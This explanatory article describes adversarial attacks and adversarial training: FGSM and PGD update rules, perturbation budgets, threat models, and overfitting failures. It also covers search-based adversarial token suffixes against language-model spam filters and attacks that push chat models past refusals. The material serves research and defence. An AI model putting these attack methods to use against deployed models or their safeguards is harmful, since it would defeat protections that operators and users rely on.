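# Adversarial training as a defence, and why undefended models withstand only low-budget attacks

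## What an attack is and how its budget is measured

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer attacks the model during training and adds the altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. Attacking a model means deliberately altering an input so that the model makes a mistake or breaks its rules. The altered input is called an adversarial input, or in many papers an "adversarial example". Such attacks are older than today's AI. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their emails to get them past filters. They drew much more attention after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks would misclassify pictures altered with changes that people could not see.

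In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the colour values in a photograph of a panda by an amount equal to the smallest bit of an ordinary image file, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. They describe the result in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that the answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon".

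An attack can also alter text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) built spam filters out of language models. One legitimate email in their data is an automatic notice that a schedule has failed to download. To try to make the filter answer "spam", a search program added ten tokens (the words and word fragments in which a language model reads text) to the end, starting "honesty debtors rheumatoid". The email is an example of the search's output, not a documented success. The added text is easy to see, whereas the change to the panda is invisible. In both cases, though, the right answer stays the same, so a new answer from the model would be an error.

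### What the attacker may do

An unrestricted attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of an actual gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label, so a test needs rules. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls these rules the threat model and builds it from assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or, in a "targeted" attack, one particular error. Someone testing a malware detector cares about malicious programs that pass as benign, and hardly at all about the reverse. Success rates under different threat models are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, makes this point with two measures of different risks, how often a planted backdoor fires and how far an adversarial patch degrades a system's work.

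The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separates attackers who see the model's probabilities from those who see only its final label. A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial input against another model and trying it on the target. This often works.

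Researchers generally prefer to test defences white-box, even though many real products keep their weights secret. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. A model that withstands white-box attackers should also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse is not true. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, and give little weight to a defence that has survived only off-the-shelf attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that in black-box tests the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries.

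Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. After an attacker alters all 1,000, the model still gets 360 of those 900 right, and the 100 it originally got wrong stay wrong. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 36%. The attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks, is the share of the 900 originally correct images that the model now gets wrong, which is 540 of 900, or 60%. A chat model's reply has no label to check against, so Howe and colleagues use another language model to judge whether the reply answers a harmful request, and they count only requests that the chat model refused before the attack.

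Robust accuracy should mean accuracy under the worst change that the threat model permits. That change usually can't be computed exactly, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack tried, and a better attack can lower the figure. If a paper reports 99% and later attacks cut this to 80%, 80% is the number to cite, and Carlini and colleagues say that the original result is wrong. Mathematical certificates can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. But Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that most such methods either fail to scale to large datasets or add a lot of computation, and that a wide gap remains between what certificates guarantee and what attacks achieve.

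### The size of the change

People who speak of a low-budget attack may mean that the attacker can change the input only a little, or they may mean that the attacker cannot spend much on the search for a good change. The permitted change is the perturbation budget, which papers write as ε. For images the usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity"), which is simply the largest change to any single value in the image:

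max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and i indexes the colour values. The limit applies to each value separately. Within this limit, the attacker may change any number of pixels, including all of them, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains.

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each number by up to 8. If an orange pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 4, the attacker can set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 12, since colour values cannot be negative. The pixel stays orange throughout these ranges. On the scale from 0 to 1 that many papers use, 8/255 is about 0.031, or 3% of the range. The smallest possible change is 1/255, because the file cannot store finer differences,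 and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should not respond to anything below that precision.

Text has no natural counterpart to ε. In the usual tests of language models, as Schwinn and colleagues describe them, the attacker may alter the input as much as they like, as long as it remains text. Howe and colleagues set a limit by fixing the number of added tokens at ten for two of their attacks and 25 for a third. This budget is looser than ε because ten well-chosen words could change what an email is about, whereas moving every colour value by 8 will not turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon. For most of their tasks, Howe and colleagues therefore checked a sample of attacked texts by hand to make sure the correct labels still held.

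### The search and what it costs

A white-box attacker usually finds the change by following the gradient of the loss. The loss L is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the weights to bring L down; an attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to push L up. The gradient of L with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to move each colour value to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

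x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label and θ is the model's weights. The sign function reduces the gradient for each value to its direction, +1 or −1, so multiplying by ε moves each value by the full budget. A value whose gradient is exactly zero does not change. The method takes one gradient computation. For logistic regression, a very simple classifier, the result is the most damaging change possible within ε. In a deep network the loss can curve, so the best direction at the original image may no longer be the best a few colour steps away.

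Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curve by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack of this kind. Its update is

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)))

where α is the size of one step. (The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) The clip operation pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget. For a single colour value, *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) writes it out in a form equivalent to min(x₀ + ε, max(x₀ − ε, a)), with x₀ for the original value and a for the value after the step. The attacker must also clip to the range from 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, or the result is not a valid image.

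On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point inside the budget. Suppose the random start moves the green value of 120 from the earlier example to 123. If the gradient stays positive, the first two steps take the value to 125 and then 127. The third takes it to 129, which the clip returns to 128, and it stays there unless the gradient changes sign. A targeted attack uses the same procedure, but it computes the loss for the answer the attacker wants and steps to reduce that loss.

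Each step of an attack takes computation, and the total is the attack compute. Researchers measure it in gradient steps, in queries to a model whose weights are secret, or in arithmetic operations. Howe and colleagues report both iterations and operations, because one iteration takes more operations against a large model than against a small one. To compare models of different sizes, they divide the attack's operations by those used in each model's pretraining, the long first stage of its training.

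Researchers disagree about whether attack compute should count towards robustness. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a defence that raises the time for finding an adversarial input from one second to ten has not made the model any more robust. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries as well as against ε, and they call a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps more resistant than one that does so after 10. Schwinn and colleagues also want computational effort in the threat model, because real attackers have to pay for it. Cryptography does assume attackers with bounded computing power, as Mądry and colleagues remark, but its bound separates feasible attacks from infeasible ones, and a tenfold increase in attack time is far too small to do that.

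For white-box attacks on images, the stricter view seems right. At 8/255 on the common image datasets, these attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and Carlini and colleagues think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A limit on compute can describe a real attacker when the attack is black-box or the target is a large language model. Black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries, and a company could notice that many or charge for them. A step against a large language model takes far more compute than a step against a small image classifier.

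A strong attack searches thoroughly within its limits, so strength is distinct from either budget. FGSM at 64/255 is a weak attack with a large perturbation budget, while PGD at 2/255, run from several starting points until it stops improving, is a strong attack with a small one. More compute helps up to a point. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If the success rate does not rise, the search has probably converged. But a search can remain weak even after thousands of steps, because some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial inputs (gradient masking). A model may therefore survive a test because the budget was small or because the search was poor.

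The PGD update does not carry over directly to text because tokens are discrete, and no token lies a small step from "honesty" towards "debtors". Automated attacks instead search over the added tokens. A program tries replacements, keeps those that bring the model closer to the attacker's goal, and repeats until it succeeds or runs out of compute. The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with their length, and Schwinn and colleagues report that such programs still do worse than skilled people and often fail even against undefended models. A failed automated attack on a chat model is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an image classifier.

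### Undefended models

An undefended model is one whose training included no adversarial inputs. Most chat models have had safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. But a model is still undefended if those requests were in ordinary wording and nobody attacked it to find versions it would fail to refuse. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a commercial product is undefended. Howe and colleagues observe that the safety training of public-facing models can include adversarial inputs, and Schwinn and colleagues add that a product's apparent robustness may come from a filter around the model rather than the model itself.

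The claim that an undefended model holds up only while the attacker's budget is small comes out of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that answer questions about pictures. One of these, LLaVA-v1.5, has had no adversarial training. The paper's own hypothesis is narrower and concerns when extra computation at answering time helps a model resist an attack, but the reasoning behind it applies more widely. A small ε keeps the attacked picture close to the pictures on which the model trained, where its ordinary abilities still work, while a large ε can make the picture unlike anything in the training data. On this reasoning, adversarial training would help by adding such pictures to the data. The paper reports ε and the number of PGD steps separately, so its results bear on both meanings of a small budget.

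The claim about ε is trivial at the extremes. An ε of zero allows no attack, and an ε of half the colour range lets the attacker turn any picture solid grey, so that no model can do better than guess, however it was trained. The open question is how large ε must be between these extremes before an undefended model fails, and how much adversarial training raises that threshold. The claim about compute also depends on ε. If no adversarial input exists within the permitted change, a longer search will not find one, so a model that fails within a few steps at 8/255 might withstand any number of steps at a small enough ε.

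## How adversarial training works

The first researchers to train on adversarial inputs mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial inputs with a slow search and thought these inputs lay in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

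To defend against adversarial inputs, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of them, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the original training set. The method resembled hard-negative mining, in which computer-vision engineers find training examples that a model gets wrong and train on those more. A small network trained this way misclassified less than 1.2% of clean test digits, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with only an ordinary safeguard against overfitting. The gain appeared only when they attacked the network's inner layers as well as its input.

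The one-step attack FGSM made all this much cheaper. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked each picture with it during training and minimised the average of two losses, one on the clean picture and one on the attacked version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still made 86.2% and 90.4% errors under attack, so the benefit came from the direction of the changes. The 17.9% applies only to FGSM, and a model trained on FGSM can do far worse against a longer search.

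### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues turned the recipe into a precise goal in 2017. They trained for the smallest possible worst-case loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change the attacker adds to the picture, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximisation is an attack. It holds the weights θ fixed and searches for the permitted change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation searches for weights that make the average of those worst losses small. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

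Suppose training could produce either of two settings of the weights. Setting A gives a loss of 0.1 on a clean picture and 3.0 under the worst permitted change. Setting B gives 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select A because it has the lower loss on the clean picture. Adversarial training would select B, whose loss is slightly higher on the clean picture but much lower in the worst case.

If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no permitted change to it can fool the model. To see how close PGD comes to that maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The searches ended at many different places with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

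*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2021) points out that when the search for the maximum loss is imperfect, training reduces only a lower bound on that maximum, because the loss the search finds is at or below it. The true maximum can stay high while the bound falls.

The justification for the outer step also has a gap. By Danskin's theorem, a developer can compute the gradient at the worst-case input as if that input were fixed, and following this gradient downhill will reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily throughout their runs.

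### One training step

With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, one step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels. A typical batch has 128.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every picture in the batch with seven-step PGD from a random start.
3. Give each attacked picture the label of the original. An altered frog keeps the label "frog".
4. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
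5. Throw the attacked pictures away and draw the next batch.

Training takes many epochs, or passes through the whole training set. In each epoch, every picture gets a new attack from a new random start. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within one training step.

The third step assumes that the attacked picture still shows a frog, and nobody checks. Goodfellow and colleagues call this a "heuristic labeler" because it copies labels from nearby points. If ε were large enough to turn the frog into a convincing toad, the procedure would train the model to call a toad a frog.

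The attacks have to be new because each update changes the model's weights, and with them the directions in which the loss rises. A stored set of attacks would just be a second fixed dataset, which the model could learn while remaining vulnerable to newly computed attacks. The finished CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean pictures and 86.0% of pictures altered by PGD attacks built against a normally trained copy of the same network. PGD attacks built against the model itself cut its accuracy to 45.8%. Attacks computed before training began would therefore have been nearly useless as hard examples by the end.

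Some developers add attacks built against other, fixed models to the training data. This method, called ensemble adversarial training, is meant to defend against black-box attackers. Mądry and colleagues note that a white-box PGD attacker can still reliably fool the resulting networks.

### What it costs

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to find how the loss changes with the weights or the input. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per update. A K-step attack adds K more pairs, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of 128, so ordinary training needs 391 pairs of passes per epoch, while training with seven-step PGD needs 3,128.

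In practice the factor can be slightly lower. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, about seven times as long. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it mentions two earlier teams that needed 53 and 128 graphics processors, so few university groups could have repeated their work.

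### Clean and attacked inputs as two domains

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. An attacker breaks this assumption by using the model itself to work out how to alter inputs so that it makes mistakes. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats clean and attacked pictures as two separate domains. The idea comes from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on one kind of data, such as photographs, can be made to work on another, such as sketches.

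In domain adaptation terms, an undefended model fails because it was trained on the clean domain and the attacker tests it on the adversarial domain. As Bashivan and colleagues describe it, the inner maximisation draws samples from the adversarial domain, and the outer minimisation trains on them. Inputs that were out-of-distribution become in-distribution. Unlike in ordinary domain adaptation, the adversarial domain changes whenever the weights change, and the developer already has its labels, copied from the clean pictures.

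A picture that a person cannot tell from a training picture can still be far from the training data in the network's later layers. According to Song and colleagues, a change too small to see can grow as it passes from layer to layer, until the clean and attacked versions of a picture are far apart in the representation the network uses to compute its answer.

Bashivan and colleagues make the account quantitative by borrowing a theorem:

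error on attacked inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + ½ d + c

Here d measures how well a classifier of a given type could use the network's internal features to distinguish the two domains, and c is a constant. If the features of clean and attacked pictures were indistinguishable, d would be zero, and a model with a 5% error rate on clean pictures would have an error rate of at most 5% plus c on attacked ones. The bound holds for only one distribution of attacked inputs. A different attack method or a larger ε produces another distribution, with its own d.

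The account therefore predicts good protection near the attacks used in training and less protection further away, and several results fit this. When Mądry and colleagues varied the attack budget ε in their tests, their models did at least as well below the training value as at it, and the MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed that value. McDonald and colleagues compared the undefended LLaVA-v1.5 with FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, a version whose image-reading part had trained on attacks at 2/255. At a test budget of 16/255, PGD needed 18.8 steps on average to break the trained version and 5.7 to break the undefended one. At 64/255 it needed 6.7 and 6.2, so the advantage had almost disappeared. These averages cover only four images with three attacks on each.

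Random noise is harder for the domain account to explain. A digit buried in noise is also unlike anything in the training set, yet the networks of Szegedy and colleagues still classified half of such digits correctly. Being unlike the training data is evidently not enough to cause an error, so the direction of the change must matter a great deal. The domain account describes what adversarial training adds to the data, but it does not explain why such small changes in the wrong direction reduce an undefended model's accuracy so much. The theories of margins and linearity address that question.

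### Choosing the attack and the loss

The developer first has to pick ε. A larger value covers more attacks but makes the training task harder, and accuracy on clean pictures usually falls. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that an ImageNet model trained at 2/255 classified 60.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 55.5% for one trained by the same method at 4/255.

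Training with more attack steps also increases robustness, but it lowers clean accuracy and takes longer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Shafahi and colleagues trained one model on two-step PGD and another on seven-step PGD. The two-step model reached 67.9% clean accuracy and 16.5% robust accuracy under a 100-step attack. The seven-step model reached 59.9% and 22.5%, and took two and a half times as long to train. The number of steps matters less at a small ε, because the loss is nearly linear within the budget and a single step ends up near the point that PGD would find.

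The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained on PGD attacks sometimes gave the same answer for every picture, although the same networks could learn the ordinary task. Fitting every point in a box around each picture requires a more complicated decision boundary than fitting the pictures alone.

Another choice is whether to keep clean pictures in the batch. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and attacked pictures equally, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) compares a mixed method with the model of Mądry and colleagues. The mixed method scored 85.3% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 45.9% under 20-step PGD, while the model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% and 47.0%. This comparison gives no evidence that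 including clean pictures preserves more clean accuracy, but the gaps are small, and other differences between the two models could account for them.

Zhang and colleagues offer a more deliberate way to set the balance. They split the errors under attack into ordinary errors, on pictures that the model gets wrong anyway, and boundary errors, on pictures that it gets right but that lie within ε of a different answer. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

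L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the model's output on the clean picture, f(x), with the correct label. The second compares f(x) with the output on an attacked version, f(x′), and penalises any difference. The second term does not use the correct label, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled pictures. The attack now searches for the picture on which the model's output differs most from f(x). It has to start from a slightly altered picture, because at x itself the difference and its gradient are both zero.

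The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two goals. On CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, Zhang and colleagues got 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at a weight of 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at a weight of 5. On MNIST, changing the weight hardly affected clean accuracy, probably because the task is so easy.

All of these choices apply to other kinds of input if the inner step works on them. Words can't be changed in small gradient steps, so some developers instead attack a language model's internal representations, which can.

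### Free and fast training

A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the input image with little extra computation. Ordinary PGD training uses only one of these gradients on each pass. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues uses both, so each pass updates the weights and takes one attack step. The method repeats each batch m times so that the attack can build up, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same.

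On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, free training took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training. The model reached 86.0% clean and 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for seven-step PGD training. Repeating each batch too many times lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10. The method is still in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies transfer attacks.

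Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM but started each attack from a random point within ε before taking the single step. This "fast" method needs two pairs of passes per update, one for the attack and one for the weights, but it needs few epochs. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. The usual comparison, with some 80 hours for the original PGD training, overstates the method's advantage, because Wong and colleagues also used a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that cuts the number of epochs. With the same speed-ups, PGD training and free training each reached 45% in about 17 minutes.

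The table gives results from Wong and colleagues for longer runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with these speed-ups. The test attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |

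In Wong and colleagues' own figures, robust accuracy is more than four points lower with fast training than with PGD training, although they describe fast training as just as effective. The loss is modest for a run nearly six times shorter. The last row shows a complete failure.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It mainly affects training on one-step attacks. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM jumps and can even exceed accuracy on clean pictures. Clean accuracy does not drop, so a developer who tests only with the attack used in training would think the run was going unusually well.

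A model trained on one-step attacks can remain vulnerable to PGD because those attacks produce only a few of the allowed perturbations. When FGSM has no random start, a pixel's green value of 120 almost always becomes 112 or 128 at ε = 8, so the model never trains on 115 or 125. Training can then lower the loss by correcting predictions only at the extremes, while the loss rises between them. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can reach these intermediate points.

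Teymourian and colleagues demonstrate this on a collapsed model that had trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM was high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255, so a smaller attack is not always easier to withstand. Under the domain account, accuracy depends on whether the attack resembles those in the training data, and the 2/255 attack did not.

A random start helps because it scatters the attacked pictures through the inside of the box. When Wong and colleagues raised the step to 16/255, which forces every value back to the edge of the box wherever it starts, robust accuracy returned to 0.0%. Random starts don't always prevent this collapse at ordinary step sizes either. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports it in fast training with random starts and in free training.

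The simplest precaution is to run PGD on a small batch of training pictures from time to time and stop training as soon as accuracy under attack collapses. For the model in the last row of the table, stopping early preserved 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%. GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, penalises the model when its gradients at nearby points differ. This prevents the collapse but uses up some of the time saved by fast training.

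Teymourian and colleagues get early warning of the collapse by comparing the gradient used to build the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. This takes almost no extra computation because training can supply both gradients anyway. In one run, the two began to diverge around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly differed. Their method, SORA, uses a closely related measure to adjust the attack's step size, which it also varies at random. It avoided the collapse across the datasets and networks they tried, using the same settings throughout.

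### Robust overfitting

Training on multi-step PGD has a problem that develops more slowly, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the model throughout. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

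Robust overfitting appears as a growing gap in accuracy between training pictures and new pictures under the same attack. In catastrophic overfitting, the gap is between accuracy under a weak attack and under a strong one, and it appears even on the training pictures. A PGD test on the training pictures would reveal catastrophic overfitting, but its results could keep improving during robust overfitting, so a developer also needs to test on held-out pictures.

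Rice and colleagues saw the decline on all four image datasets they tried. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to about 14.5% at the end of training, although the final figure varied a lot. Ordinary training rarely shows this decline, and developers usually run it for as long as they can. One possible reason for the difference, on the domain account, is that the inner step adds attacked versions of only the training pictures, so the model can come to fit the surroundings of those pictures without learning what to do around others.

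Stopping early was the best single remedy. Rice and colleagues also tried standard weight penalties and several ways of varying the training pictures, but none of these alone beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Adding unlabelled pictures could beat it, but only at certain epochs, and test results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

This finding undercuts many claims of progress. TRADES had appeared to beat the model of Mądry and colleagues, 56.6% to 47.0%. Rice and colleagues found that the TRADES result depended on stopping training early, and that it fell to 49.4% when training continued. They also found that plain PGD training reached 56.8% when stopped at its best point. They chose that point using test accuracy, which makes the figure slightly optimistic, but the published TRADES score had the same advantage.

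## Theory of why ordinary training leaves a small margin

A linear classifier shows most clearly why the direction of a change matters so much more than its size, because the arithmetic is exact.

### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Suppose it answers "frog" when the score is positive and "toad" when it is negative. Write the correct label y as +1 for a frog and −1 for a toad. The margin of a picture is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive whenever the answer is right. An attacker with budget ε moves every value by ε in whichever direction hurts. Value i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin, and the whole attack takes off

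ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

So the classifier fails once ε exceeds m/‖w‖₁.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, scaled here from 0 to 1. If every weight has size 0.01 and the margin is 0.5, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72 and the threshold is 0.5/30.72 = 0.0163, or about 4/255. At the usual test budget of 8/255, the attack reduces the margin of 0.5 by 0.96.

If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel. The score typically changes by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is 0.55 here. This change is about 55 times smaller than the one the attack causes with the same ε. At ε = 4/255, the noise typically moves the score by 0.009. To move it by 0.5, ε would have to be nine tenths of the colour range.

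Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial inputs by this sum of many tiny changes. Their logistic regression model had a 1.6% error rate when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% when FGSM could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range.

A linear classifier is fragile when it relies on many inputs that each carry very little evidence. Adding inputs doesn't by itself lower the threshold, because if every added pixel carried as much evidence for the right answer as the existing ones, m and ‖w‖₁ would grow together. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten doesn't change the threshold either, since it multiplies m and ‖w‖₁ by the same factor. The attacker needs only the signs of the weights, which a single gradient computation gives, so even a tight limit on attack compute wouldn't protect the classifier, and only a small ε does.

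### What adversarial training does to the weights

Ordinary logistic regression minimises log(1 + exp(−m)). Under the worst attack the margin is m − ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

Each training step now adds a multiple of y·xᵢ to weight i, and the attack term moves the weight towards zero by the same multiple of ε. The multiple is largest for pictures that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong. A weight can therefore leave zero only if the average of y·xᵢ, counting these pictures most, is larger than ε in absolute value. Inputs with a weaker link to the label get no weight.

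Suppose this removes 2,048 of the 3,072 weights in the example above and reduces the margin from 0.5 to 0.4. Then ‖w‖₁ is 10.24, and the threshold rises from about 4/255 to about 10/255.

Engineers have long penalised large weights by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Adversarial training puts the term ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss function, so its effect fades once the margin is comfortably larger than ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a coefficient of 0.0025 made an ordinary penalty on the first layer of an MNIST network too strong, leaving the network with over 5% errors on its training set, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

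Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the usual building blocks of deep networks behave almost linearly because this makes the networks easy to train. But deep networks are not linear, and unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can in principle keep its answer constant in a region around each training picture. This leaves the question of why ordinary training does not find such a network.

### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

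One explanation is that the fragile network is more accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a dataset where this is true by design. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong input, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. The other d inputs are weak. Each is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred a small distance η from zero in the direction of the label.

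With d = 10,000 weak inputs and η = 0.03, a single weak input has the right sign 51% of the time. The average of all of them has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack cannot change the sign of the strong input.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against this attack, however much data it is trained on. For a slightly larger η, they also prove that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both by relying on the strong input. On MNIST, their ordinary linear classifier put weight even on pixels weakly linked to the label, while the adversarially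 trained one dropped pixels below a cut-off, as expected from the derivation above.

In a sense, the proof assumes its most striking conclusion, because no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on its dataset. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so such a classifier may well exist for photographs. But a model could still rely on weak patterns in photographs if such patterns exist and ordinary training rewards their use.

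Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that useful but non-robust features exist. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with that label after the worst permitted change to the input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation. Nothing in ordinary training favours useful features that are robust over those that are not.

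Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training picture, and run a targeted PGD attack until the classifier gives that answer. A dog, say, becomes a "frog", though to a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the attacked picture with the wrong class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone, then test it on clean pictures with correct labels.

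To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because the attacks changed each picture so little. The square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ2 norm) was at most 0.5, which is about 2/255 per colour value if spread evenly. When the wrong class was chosen at random, the new classifier still got 63.3% of clean test pictures right, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

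A harder version gave each class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs were labelled "frog". A classifier that learned the visible shapes from this set would call every clean dog a frog and score close to zero. The classifier actually trained on it scored 43.7%. On nine broad classes drawn from ImageNet, the easier version gave 87.9% and the harder one 64.4%.

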